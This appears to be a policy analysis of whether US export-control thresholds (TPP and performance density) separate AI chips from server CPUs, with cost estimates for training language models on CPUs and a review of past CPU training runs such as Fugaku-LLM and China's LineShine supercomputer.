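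Many scientific customers would hardly notice if CPUs lost their matrix units. In 2020, The Next Platform reported that Satoshi Matsuoka's group in Japan was sceptical of putting these units in general-purpose processors. Only nine of the 77 scientific computing benchmarks the group examined performed dense matrix multiplication or called a library to do it. Scientists have adopted more AI since then, so the share may now be higher.

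BIS does not appear to have decided whether to control CPUs. The list of chip types in its February 2025 text still omits them, and its January 2026 rule gives two GPUs, the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X, as examples. In April, AMD (2026) published export figures for its EPYC server CPUs, but gave only their adjusted peak performance, not their TPP. BIS adopted adjusted peak performance as a measure for computers in 2006 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*, 2006). It counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, so it leaves out the low-precision work that dominates AI training.

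The November 2026 rule on remote access makes the question more pressing. If lower-tier CPUs count towards its limit of 12 million TPP, about 3,950 Xeon 8592+ chips would reach it. Many cloud providers have that many server CPUs and don't intend to train AI models.

### A newer Xeon and China's LX2

Newer CPUs come closer to the upper tier or pass it. Intel's Xeon 6980P, launched in September 2024, has 128 cores that run at 3.2 GHz when all are boosted. At that speed, the same calculation gives about 839 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a TPP of about 6,700, which is over the upper threshold of 4,800. At the base speed of 2.0 GHz, its TPP is about 4,200, which would put it in the lower tier if its silicon covers less than about 2,600 square millimetres, as it probably does. Even at the higher figure, an exporter could apply for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, because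 the chip is far below 21,000 TPP and server CPUs have much less memory bandwidth than the limit.

The bit length makes no difference for this Xeon, because it does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, and multiplying by 16 instead of 8 makes up for that. The LX2, the CPU in China's LineShine supercomputer, does not follow this pattern. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) says it has 304 cores, each with its own vector and matrix units. The peak speeds below for 64-bit and 32-bit numbers come from that report, and those for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers come from Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer*.

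| Bit length | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 60.3 | 3,859 |
| 32 | 120.6 | 3,859 |
| 16 | 240 | 3,840 |
| 8 | 960 | 7,680 |

Each halving of the bit length from 64 down to 16 doubles the LX2's speed, so its TPP hardly changes. Going from 16 bits to 8 quadruples the speed, so TPP doubles, which puts the chip in the upper tier whatever its density. At 16 bits, which is closer to what AI training uses, its TPP is below 4,800 and its tier would depend on its density. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports training models on LineShine, describes two compute dies per chip. Standard manufacturing equipment can't make a die larger than about 860 square millimetres, so the density would be at least 2.2 unless the package contained other large logic dies. A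 density of 2.2 would put the LX2 in at least the lower tier.

The US rule settles the ambiguity by using whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, so the LX2's TPP is 7,680. (China makes the LX2 for its own use, so the example tests the definition and doesn't affect American exporters.) A regulator that counted only 16-bit arithmetic would reach a different result. So would one that ignored 64-bit arithmetic to single out AI, because the table shows that the LX2 has the same TPP in 64-bit scientific simulation as in 16-bit AI training. TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, and a fast scientific processor can score as highly as an AI chip.

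The LX2's design also makes it hard to classify. It runs an operating system and ordinary programs without a separate accelerator, which makes it a CPU. But its 16-bit speed is about a quarter of an H100's, and it has 32 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second. Very few CPUs have HBM, although Intel has sold some Xeons with it.

ACE could produce odder results, because TPP counts the theoretical peak. In an imaginary CPU with 192 cores at 3 GHz, ACE would contribute a TPP of about 590 if each core computed one row of the tile per cycle, and about 9,400 if each core had enough multipliers to fill the tile in one cycle. Both versions would run the same programs, and at fairly similar speeds if XPU.pub is right about the delay in moving results out of the tile. Yet under 3A090 the second would need a full export licence and the first would need none. This gives AMD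 and Intel a reason to choose the smaller design, besides saving silicon.

### Other hard cases

Some chips combine CPU cores and a GPU in one package. AMD's MI300A, which Dongarra lists as the processor in the American supercomputer El Capitan, has 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU computing units. The rule adds up all the processing units on an integrated circuit, so it treats the chip the same whether AMD calls it a CPU or a GPU. The MI300A performs about 980 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of about 15,700, nearly all of it from the GPU part.

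Laptop processors are easier to classify. Many now contain a neural processing unit, a small circuit that runs AI models using little power. Microsoft requires this unit to perform at least 40 trillion operations per second in computers branded as Copilot+ PCs. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 320, and even with the laptop's graphics circuits the total usually stays under 1,600. Because these chips are not for data centres, they would be exempt at any TPP below 4,800. Someone could still connect thousands of laptops, but each would add little computing power and the connections between them would be slow.

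Gaming GPUs are harder to classify because they use much the same circuits as data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, has a TPP of about 5,300, which is too high for the exemption. Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with some of the computing cores switched off. Its TPP is about 4,700, which is low enough for a chip sold for gaming to be exempt. A data-centre chip with the same TPP would need a licence unless it had an exceptionally large area of silicon. Buyers can still put gaming cards into servers, though these cards have less memory than data-centre GPUs and slower connections to one another.

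The same market test can separate gaming GPUs from data-centre GPUs, but it cannot separate server CPUs from AI chips, because it identifies where a chip will be used. It exempts chips in consumer products, whereas Intel designs and sells its server Xeons for data centres, whether the customer wants to train a neural network or run a payroll.

The rule lists FPGAs by name, but an FPGA's speed depends on the circuit its owner loads, so an exporter can calculate its TPP by adding up the throughput of the fixed multipliers that most FPGAs contain. Intel's Stratix 10 NX, an FPGA with extra multipliers for AI, peaks at 143 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 1,140, below both tiers. An FPGA with many more multipliers would be covered, and its maker would struggle to argue that it was a general-purpose chip, because those multipliers would be there mainly for neural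 networks.

A rule based on TPP can also miss an AI chip. After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia made the H20 for China by disabling much of an H100-type chip's arithmetic while keeping its fast memory. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. Its density of 2.9 is also low enough to avoid the other row of that tier. The H20 therefore has a lower TPP than the Xeon 8592+, at about 3,040, but it is much better at running large language models because they depend heavily on memory speed. In April 2025, the US government imposed a separate licence requirement on the H20.

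Performance density distinguishes CPUs from full-strength AI chips better than TPP does. The Xeon 8592+ has a density of about 2 and the H100 about 19, because a CPU uses much of its silicon for caches and control circuits. But density doesn't matter once a chip reaches 4,800 TPP, so a very large CPU such as the Xeon 6980P can fall in the upper tier. Density also doesn't distinguish the H20 from CPUs.

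Only some of these errors weaken the rule. If it covers a Xeon that nobody would use for training, Intel loses sales and BIS has more applications to read, but this gives developers no way round the controls. They would have a way round if the rule did not cover a powerful chip, but the thresholds limit how powerful an uncovered data-centre chip can be. Such a chip has a TPP below 4,800, about 30 per cent of an H100's, and can approach that figure only with about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, nearly four times as much as an H100 has.

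The first premise therefore holds only in part. A rule can separate powerful chips from weak ones, whatever their makers call them, but the present US rule does not separate AI chips from CPUs. CSET expects a growing share of CPUs to cross the thresholds as manufacturing improves. If BIS keeps the current thresholds, more ordinary servers will need licences. If it raises them or exempts CPUs to avoid this, developers will be able to buy more computing power without a licence.

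## How much more training costs on CPUs

A developer who can buy powerful CPUs without a licence gains little if training on them costs far more than training on specialised hardware. The penalty factor k is the cost of training on CPUs divided by the cost on specialised hardware. Estimates of k from 2020 range from 10 to 10,000. At recent prices, k is roughly 7 for a server CPU with a matrix extension and roughly 40 for one without, though both figures depend heavily on the software.

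### The estimates of 2020

The best-known estimates come from *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, a report for CSET by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, published in April 2020, two and a half years before the US first restricted exports of AI chips. They wrote that AI chips were tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient (in computations per unit of energy) than CPUs. They concluded that a developer using CPUs, or even older AI chips, would find it "virtually impossible" to stay at the frontier. They also equated a thousandfold advantage in efficiency with 26 years of progress in CPUs. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so this assumes that CPU efficiency doubles every 2.6 years.

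Those figures cover training and inference together. *Why AI Chips Matter*, a shorter brief (Khan, 2020), estimates that for training alone, AI chips are 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective than ordinary chips such as CPUs. Khan multiplied this range by 10 to account for modern manufacturing, which produces smaller transistors, giving 100 to 10,000. The larger range compares a new AI chip with an old CPU. For a developer choosing between new chips, the relevant range is 10 to 1,000, because new server CPUs have small transistors too.

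Another well-known comparison from that period covers only inference. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake recalls a 2018 lecture in which the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson said Google's first TPU had 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a CPU.

The 2020 estimates also predate Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which arrived in its server CPUs in 2023. The estimates may have been fair for the CPUs of the time, but they don't apply to a Xeon with AMX.

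### How k breaks down

The cost of a run is the number of chip-hours it takes multiplied by the cost of one chip-hour. The number of chip-hours depends on the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, so

k = (AI chip's peak ÷ CPU's peak) × (AI chip's utilisation ÷ CPU's utilisation) × (CPU's hourly cost ÷ AI chip's hourly cost).

If an AI chip has four times the peak speed of a CPU, achieves twice the utilisation and costs 1.5 times as much per hour, then training on CPUs costs about 5.3 times as much (k = 4 × 2 ÷ 1.5).

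Memory bandwidth, software and communication between chips all affect k through utilisation, because a chip waiting for data does no arithmetic. The hourly cost consists mostly of electricity and the chip's purchase price spread over its working life.

### Peak speed and price

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9755, no matrix extension | 44 | 0.6 | 500 | $13,000 |
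| Intel Xeon 6980P, with AMX | 262 | 0.8 | 500 | $12,500 |
| LX2 | 240 | 4 | 690 | not published |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 3.4 | 700 | $19,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 1,000 | $35,000 |

The EPYC and Xeon speeds are calculated at the base clock, since a chip doing heavy arithmetic for months may not sustain a higher one. The Xeon has 128 cores, each performing 1,024 operations per cycle at 2.0 GHz, or about 262 trillion operations per second in total. The EPYC has only vector units. Its 64-bit peak is about 11 trillion operations per second, and its registers hold four times as many 16-bit numbers as 64-bit ones, so its 16-bit peak should be about 44 trillion. The 690-watt figure for the LX2 comes from Dongarra.

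The H100 figure agrees with the specifications of JUPITER, a German supercomputer that uses GPUs of the same generation. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives its combined 16-bit peak as 23,300 quadrillion FLOP/s, and *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) lists 23,536 GPUs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 990 trillion FLOP/s per GPU.

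The prices come from The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*, which estimated what chips cost in 2025 per trillion 64-bit operations per second. Its Nvidia prices are partly guesswork. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and a slightly faster version in the GB200 package costs about $40,000. CPUs would compare even less favourably with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

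An H100 has about 4 times the peak speed of an LX2 or a Xeon 6980P, and a B200 has about 9 times. The ratios for the EPYC are 22 and 51. The Xeon, which anyone outside the restricted countries can order from a server maker, has a slightly higher peak speed than the LX2 in China's LineShine supercomputer, but the Xeon's memory is much slower.

The gap between CPUs and GPUs is smaller when price is taken into account. At 64 bits, the EPYC costs $1,174 per trillion operations per second and the B200 costs $875, or about a quarter less. At 16 bits, the EPYC costs about $295 and the B200 about $16. Nearly all of the B200's price advantage therefore comes from its circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic, which CPU makers can also add. The Xeon, which has such circuits in the form of AMX, costs about $48 per trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is three times the B200's figure and about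 two and a half times the H100's.

### Memory

Training needs relatively little memory bandwidth, because a chip can fetch a weight once and use it for many tokens. NHR PerfLab Seminar's *Why Matrix Processing* (2025) calculates that multiplying two square matrices with N rows each takes about N/2 operations for every number the chip moves to or from memory. With N = 4,096, the chip does about 2,000 operations per number.

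A Xeon 6980P can perform about 620 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number from memory, and an H100 can perform about 590. Both figures are well below the 2,000 operations that large multiplications perform per number fetched, so either chip's memory can keep up. The Xeon's memory and arithmetic are both a quarter as fast as the H100's, so memory bandwidth adds little to k beyond the difference in peak speed.

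The LX2's HBM is slightly faster than the H100's, but its 32 gigabytes are divided into eight parts, each belonging to a cluster of 38 cores, and a core reads more slowly from any part other than its own. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports measured bandwidths of 450 gigabytes per second when a core reads from its own part, 230 from elsewhere on the same die, 170 from the other die, and 45 from the second processor in the node.

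Four gigabytes of HBM per cluster is not much memory for training, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter. Those bytes hold the weight, its correction and running averages that determine the size of the next adjustment. A model with a billion parameters therefore needs 16 gigabytes, plus room for the intermediate results of each layer. Most of this has to stay in the LX2's slower ordinary memory, and the software has to move each piece into the right part of the HBM just before the cores need it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM in one pool, so programmers have much less data movement to arrange.

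### Communication between chips

The simplest way to split a training run across chips is to give each chip a copy of the network and its own batch of text. After each step, the chips average their corrections to the network. With 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the corrections take up 14 gigabytes, and each chip has to send about 28 gigabytes per step under the usual averaging method.

Slow chips tolerate slow connections better. If each chip processes 10,000 tokens per step, a Xeon running at 15 per cent utilisation takes about 11 seconds and an H100 at 40 per cent takes about one. Sending 28 gigabytes over a 100-gigabit network connection, which is common in ordinary servers, takes a little over two seconds. That would add about a fifth to the Xeon's step but would make the H100's step three times as long. (Good software hides part of the delay by sending some corrections while the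 chip is still working out others.)

This is one reason AI clusters have expensive networks. In JUPITER, any two GPUs in the same node can exchange 300 gigabytes per second, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling*. Between nodes, each GPU has a connection of 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second. LineShine's connections are much slower within a node, but between nodes each processor has 800 gigabits per second, four times as much as a GPU in JUPITER. So a purpose-built CPU supercomputer doesn't have to have a worse network than an AI cluster, though a warehouse of ordinary web servers probably would.

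The number of chips is a bigger problem than the speed of each connection. A developer can't enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond some size extra text hardly improves each step's correction. If the useful limit is 16 million tokens per step, 32,500 H100s would each get about 490 tokens, but ten times as many Xeons would each get only about 50. With so few tokens, a chip does too little work with each weight before it has to fetch the next one. The developer can instead split the layers between chips, but then the chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout every step.

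*DiT-HC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of efficiency on up to 256 nodes of a pilot system for LineShine. When the amount of work per node stayed constant as nodes were added, 256 nodes ran at 90.6 per cent of the efficiency of one. Efficiency also fell when a fixed batch was divided among more nodes, mainly because the matrices on each node became too small to multiply efficiently.

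### Software

The *DiT-HC* experiments also show how much the speed of CPU training depends on software. The team trained a diffusion transformer, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. On a node with two LX2s, one training step of the largest version took 1,156 seconds with OpenBLAS, a free mathematics library. It took 154 seconds with the library that came with the processor and 13 seconds with the team's own software. Changing the software therefore cut the time per step by a factor of 88 on the same hardware.

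Most of the improvement over the processor's own library came from rewriting the matrix multiplication. In that library, one cluster of cores loaded a block of numbers into its own HBM, and the other clusters had to read it from that more distant memory. Many cores also competed for the same cache. The new version gave each cluster its own share of the matrix and kept the data nearby, which cut the step from 154 seconds to 16. The rest of the improvement came from further tuning how the work was divided among cores and memories.

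Developers who train on GPUs get most of the software tuning done for them. In the Earth observation study, Zhang and colleagues note that deep-learning frameworks are largely designed around GPUs, and that the time spent starting and scheduling each operation is more noticeable on CPUs. They also found that communication libraries were poorly tuned for exchanging 16-bit numbers between many CPUs.

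*DiT-HC* compares its CPU system with 16 H100s on the same training job. The two systems had similar combined peak speeds at 32 bits, but each step took 13.5 seconds on the CPUs and 7.6 seconds on the H100s. The batch size implies that the CPU system had 64 LX2s, so about seven LX2s did the work of one H100. Four would have been enough if both chips had achieved the same utilisation.

The LX2s achieved only about 2.4 per cent of their peak performance and the H100s about 4 per cent. The team had also spent far more effort on the LX2 software than on the H100s, which served as a reference, so a developer who tuned both might find a larger gap. Still, the gap measured on real hardware is far below the hundreds or thousands at the upper end of the 2020 estimates.

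### The cost of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The calculation here assumes AI chips achieve 40 per cent utilisation and CPUs 15 per cent. The CPU figure is close to the 15.7 per cent that Zhang and colleagues report for LineShine. In their list of large GPU runs, language models achieved 23 to 55 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the servers and network together cost as much as the chips, and that all the hardware lasts three years. It assumes that memory, networking and cooling add 50% to the chips' electricity use, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 50% allowance seems reasonable, since Dongarra's figures imply that LineShine draws about a third more power than its processors alone, and that may not include cooling.

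For the Xeon, 15 per cent of 262 trillion is 39.3 trillion useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore take about 25 billion chip-seconds, or 7.1 million chip-hours, so finishing in 90 days would take about 3,270 chips. Each chip, with its share of the server, costs $25,000, or 95 cents an hour over three years, which comes to $6.7 million for the run. Electricity adds $0.4 million.

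| Chip | Chips needed for 90 days | Electricity (GWh) | Cost ($ million) | k against H100 | k against B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9755 | 19,500 | 32 | 44 | 40 | 51 |
| Xeon 6980P | 3,270 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LX2, if it cost as much as the Xeon | 3,570 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| H100 | 325 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| B200 | 143 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |

These costs cover only the hardware's use during the run. A developer who had to buy the Xeons and their servers would pay about $82 million upfront, compared with $13 million for the H100s, but could use or sell the hardware afterwards. The run would take about two and a half years on only 325 Xeons and almost 15 years on 325 EPYCs.

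If efficiency stays the same as the cluster grows, the number of chips and the cost rise in proportion to the training compute.

| Chip | 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9755 | 195,000 chips, $440 million | 1.95 million chips, $4.4 billion |
| Xeon 6980P | 32,700 chips, $71 million | 327,000 chips, $710 million |
| LX2, at the Xeon's price | 35,700 chips, $80 million | 357,000 chips, $800 million |
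| H100 | 3,250 chips, $11 million | 32,500 chips, $110 million |
| B200 | 1,430 chips, $9 million | 14,300 chips, $86 million |

Training at 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take slightly fewer LX2 processors than LineShine already has. The figures for 10²⁶ are less reliable, because the batch would have to be split across hundreds of thousands of CPUs. At that scale, the Xeons would need about 245 megawatts and the EPYCs about 1,500, compared with 34 for the H100s.

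### Which assumption matters most

The CPU's utilisation affects k the most. If the Xeon achieved 40 per cent, as the H100 does in this example, k would fall from 6.5 to 2.4. At 2 per cent, k would be about 49. Both utilisation figures are extreme. Zhang and colleagues list roughly 2 per cent for an earlier training run on 16,384 Japanese CPUs, but that network had only 7 million parameters and the CPUs lacked matrix extensions. No CPU run in their list reached 40 per cent.

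Utilisation on AI chips varies too. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which is unusually useful because it counts the hours of a whole project, reports that Lucie, a French model, took 574,564 H100-hours for about 2.3 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that is only about 5 per cent of the chips' peak. The hours may include restarts and tests, but those cost money too. Xeons at 15 per cent would be slightly cheaper than a GPU run that inefficient. The comparison is lopsided, though, because a team that struggles to use H100s well is unlikely to do better on CPUs, where it would have to write more of the software itself.

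A matrix extension makes the next largest difference. The Xeon and the EPYC cost about the same and use the same amount of power, but the Xeon's k is a sixth of the EPYC's. The true difference may be smaller, since a vector unit needs less data per second and is easier to keep busy. At 40 per cent utilisation, the EPYC's k would be about 15.

Prices matter less. If an H100 cost $30,000, the Xeon's k would fall to 4.3. At the Xeon's price before Intel cut it in 2025, about $17,800, k would rise to about 9. For a developer who rents, k would be 10 if a Xeon cost as much per hour as an H100. Doubling the price of electricity leaves k almost unchanged, because electricity makes up only about 6 per cent of the cost on either chip.

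The comparison assumes training with 16-bit numbers, which favours the CPUs. Nvidia's recent chips run faster with 8-bit numbers, and the B200's peak speed doubles. Some developers already do part of their training at 8 bits. The Xeon 6980P can multiply 8-bit whole numbers, but not the 8-bit floating-point numbers that such training uses. If a developer could do the whole run at 8 bits on a B200 with the same utilisation, the Xeon's k would double to about 17. The costs also leave out the engineers who would adapt the software to CPUs. Their pay would be a large share of the cost of a $7 million run, but a much smaller share of a $700 million one.

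For CPUs with matrix extensions, k is more likely to be between 5 and 20 than in the hundreds. For CPUs without them, which most servers now in use have, 40 or 50 is realistic. The second premise still holds for both, but the margin for the newer CPUs is much smaller than the 2020 estimates suggest.

### Inference and fine-tuning

CPUs are at less of a disadvantage when running a trained model for one user. A dense language model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read every weight for each token. It uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition, so memory bandwidth limits the speed and most of the arithmetic units sit idle.

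A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits. An EPYC 9755 can read that much about 44 times a second, a Xeon 6980P 60 times and an H100 about 240 times. These rates limit how many tokens per second each chip can generate for a single user. For the same speed, the EPYC costs 3.6 times as much to buy as the H100. In training, where its lack of matrix circuits slows it down, the EPYC costs 15 times as much for the same peak speed. The Xeon costs about 2.5 times as much as the H100 in both cases, but it can get closer to its limit when generating tokens, because reading weights in order takes much less tuning than training does.

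Newer CPUs have faster memory, but so do the GPUs used alongside them. Nvidia's Vera CPU reaches up to 1.2 terabytes per second, according to ITmedia's *「AI＝GPU」がもはや昔の常識に 「CPU」に何が起きるのか*, and Techzine gives 1.6 terabytes per second for AMD's Venice. Techzine puts the combined memory bandwidth of the 72 GPUs in AMD's Helios rack at 1.7 petabytes per second. That is about 24 terabytes per second per GPU, or about 15 times as much as Venice.

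Many companies accept the remaining gap because inference needs few chips and they already own CPUs. A GPU server also has to move data between its CPU and its GPUs, which can delay an answer. CSET found that Alibaba Cloud was advertising Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and that the South Korean company Naver was replacing GPUs with Xeons for some applications. As far as CSET knew, companies were using CPUs mainly for inference, not for training new models. Intel likewise recommends AMX for preparing data and running models when it presents Xeon 6 as a companion to GPUs.

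The AI chip regains its advantage when a company serves many users at once. The chip can then process tokens from many conversations together and use each weight many times, as it does in training.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on new data, takes less work than pre-training but uses the same arithmetic, so k need not be any lower. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Under the same assumptions as before, this would take about 18 minutes and cost roughly 50 cents on one H100, or take about three hours and cost roughly $3 on one Xeon.

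CPUs can even have an advantage in memory. Adjusting all 7 billion weights takes about 112 gigabytes of memory, which is more than an H100 has but fits in the ordinary memory of a large server. Developers can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, reducing both the memory and the arithmetic needed. A 6.5-fold increase in cost is therefore no real obstacle to modifying an open model of this size on CPUs. For the pre-training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes more than two million times as much computing, the same increase adds $6 million.

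## Models that have been trained on CPUs

Real training runs are a check on these calculations. Programmers train small networks on CPUs every day, but large CPU runs are rare. The table lists the best-known large runs and what the researchers reported doing in each.

| Year | Model | Processors | Parameters | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's image network | 16,000 CPU cores | 1 billion | three days |
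| 2019 | SLIDE's product classifier | one 44-core server | about 100 million | about an hour |
| 2022 | BaGuaLu | 96,000 Sunway chips | 14.5 trillion | speed test at 1 exaFLOP/s |
| 2024 | Fugaku-LLM | 13,824 A64FX chips | 13 billion | 380 billion tokens |
| 2026 | Satellite-image model on LineShine | 40,960 LX2 chips | 6.3 billion | speed test at 1.54 exaFLOP/s, and 50 further steps |
| 2026 | Atomic model on LineShine | 40,960 LX2 chips | 11.5 billion | 1,000 steps at up to 1.2 exaFLOP/s |

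An exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of a thousand H100s.

### Google's network and its repetition on GPUs

In 2012, Google researchers led by Quoc Le trained a network with about a billion connections on 10 million images from YouTube videos. The run took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. The images were unlabelled, but one unit in the network came to respond to cats and another to human faces. After further training with labels, the network sorted pictures into about 22,000 categories with 15.8 per cent accuracy, a relative improvement of 70 per cent on the previous best.

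A year later, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and others trained a network of similar size and type in a couple of days on three servers containing 12 gaming GPUs. (Ng had also worked on the Google experiment.) With 16 servers, they could train a network of 11 billion parameters.

In 2014, Nvidia said that Google's machines cost $5 million and drew 600 kilowatts, while the three GPU servers cost $33,000 and drew 4 kilowatts. Since both runs took about the same time, the penalty factor k would be about 150. Nvidia had an obvious interest in a large figure, and the chips weren't the only difference. Coates's team connected its servers with InfiniBand, a fast network designed for supercomputers, and needed far fewer machines to work together. Still, 150 is well within the range of 10 to 1,000 that Khan estimated in 2020, and Google's CPUs had no matrix extensions.

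### SLIDE

SLIDE, a program from researchers at Rice University and Intel, seemed to reverse this result in 2019. On a server with 44 CPU cores, it trained a network in about an hour. Google's TensorFlow software took three and a half hours to train the same network to the same accuracy on an Nvidia V100, then a leading AI chip.

SLIDE achieved this by leaving out most of the arithmetic. The researchers used networks that choose among hundreds of thousands of labels, such as the 670,000 products in an Amazon dataset. For each example, ordinary training software calculates a score for every product, although nearly all the scores are close to zero and hardly affect the correction to the network's weights. SLIDE instead uses locality-sensitive hashing to group units with similar weights. For each example, it looks up the group most likely to give high scores, then calculates scores and corrects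 weights only for the units in that group. It skips about 99.5 per cent of the units in the large output layer, and periodically regroups the units as their weights change.

Skipping scattered calculations suits a CPU, which has plenty of memory and handles unpredictable lookups well. A GPU gains less from this because its arithmetic units work in step.

The experiment therefore compared two algorithms as well as two chips. TensorFlow on the same CPU was about ten times slower than SLIDE, so the CPU would have been much slower than the GPU if both had done the full calculation. The researchers also tested a simpler way of skipping labels on the GPU, but it was less accurate.

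SLIDE's method would also save much less computation in a language model. The product classifier had only one small layer before its very large output layer, so nearly all the computation went into choosing among labels. A language model with 70 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens might have about 1 billion weights in its output layer, so skipping that layer entirely would save about 1.5 per cent of the arithmetic. The rest of the arithmetic is in layers where far more of the units matter for each token.

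Developers of large language models have not widely adopted SLIDE. To reduce arithmetic, they generally use mixture-of-experts models, which skip whole sub-networks and do ordinary matrix multiplication in the rest, so they run well on GPUs. In 2023 ThirdAI, a company co-founded by one of SLIDE's inventors, announced a language model with 2.5 billion parameters that it said it had trained only on CPUs. That model is tiny compared with frontier models. SLIDE shows that a better algorithm can make up for a slower chip on some tasks, but nobody has shown this for a large transformer.

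### BaGuaLu and Fugaku-LLM

The largest collections of CPUs used for training have been supercomputers built for scientific simulation. In 2022, Chinese researchers described BaGuaLu, a system for training mixture-of-experts models on a new Sunway supercomputer. They used 96,000 processors with more than 37 million cores, and mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. On a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, they reached just over 1 exaFLOP/s, about a fifth of the processors' 16-bit peak.

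The number of parameters exaggerates the amount of training involved, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of them for each token. The researchers also reported that the machine could hold a model with 174 trillion parameters, which mainly reflects its memory. BaGuaLu demonstrated speed and capacity but did not produce a finished model of either size. The Sunway processor is also an unusual CPU, because only a few of its 390 cores manage the work and the rest are simple cores for arithmetic.

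A Japanese group including the Tokyo Institute of Technology, Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN trained the language model Fugaku-LLM from scratch on CPUs and released it in May 2024. The model has 13 billion parameters, and the group trained it on 380 billion tokens, about 60 per cent of them Japanese. They used 13,824 of the nearly 159,000 processors in Fugaku, RIKEN's supercomputer. The processor, Fujitsu's A64FX, has HBM and long vector units but no matrix extension.

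The group cited the worldwide shortage of GPUs as a reason to show that Fugaku could train a language model. They had to adapt training software written for GPUs, and reported making matrix multiplication six times faster and communication three times faster. The model averaged 5.5 out of 10 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning. According to the group, this was the best result among open models that Japanese developers had trained on their own data.

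Training Fugaku-LLM took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, by the rule of thumb. At 10 per cent of the processors' 32-bit peak, that would take about five weeks. Thirty H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take four weeks. So CPUs without matrix extensions can train a useful language model, but Fugaku-LLM needed less than a three-hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The LineShine supercomputer

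LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, is a better test of what current CPUs can do. It has no GPUs, and its LX2 processors have matrix extensions and HBM. *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the centre designed the LX2 with Huawei. Morgan compares the LX2 and recent Xeons to a combined CPU and GPU without the graphics circuits.

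TOP500 (2026), a project that ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, put LineShine first in June 2026. The ranking uses Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. LineShine ran it at 2.198 exaFLOP/s, a fifth faster than El Capitan, the American machine that previously ranked first. Judging by the size of the problem, the run took about four and a half hours.

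LineShine is less impressive at the lower precision that AI uses. It came fourth on HPL-MxP, a related test that does most of the work with shorter numbers and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. Its score of 7.92 exaFLOP/s was 3.6 times its Linpack speed. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s, about nine times its own Linpack speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. LineShine could not have gained much more from 16-bit numbers, because the LX2's 16-bit peak is only four times its 64-bit peak. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that experts told Reuters the ranking did not make LineShine the world's fastest computer for AI.

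During Linpack, LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts and El Capitan 29.7. TOP500 classes LineShine's figure as a Level 1 measurement, the least strict kind it accepts. The two machines are fairly close in efficiency on 64-bit work, at 52 billion operations per joule for LineShine and 61 billion for El Capitan. If they drew the same power in the mixed-precision test, El Capitan did about three times as much work per joule.

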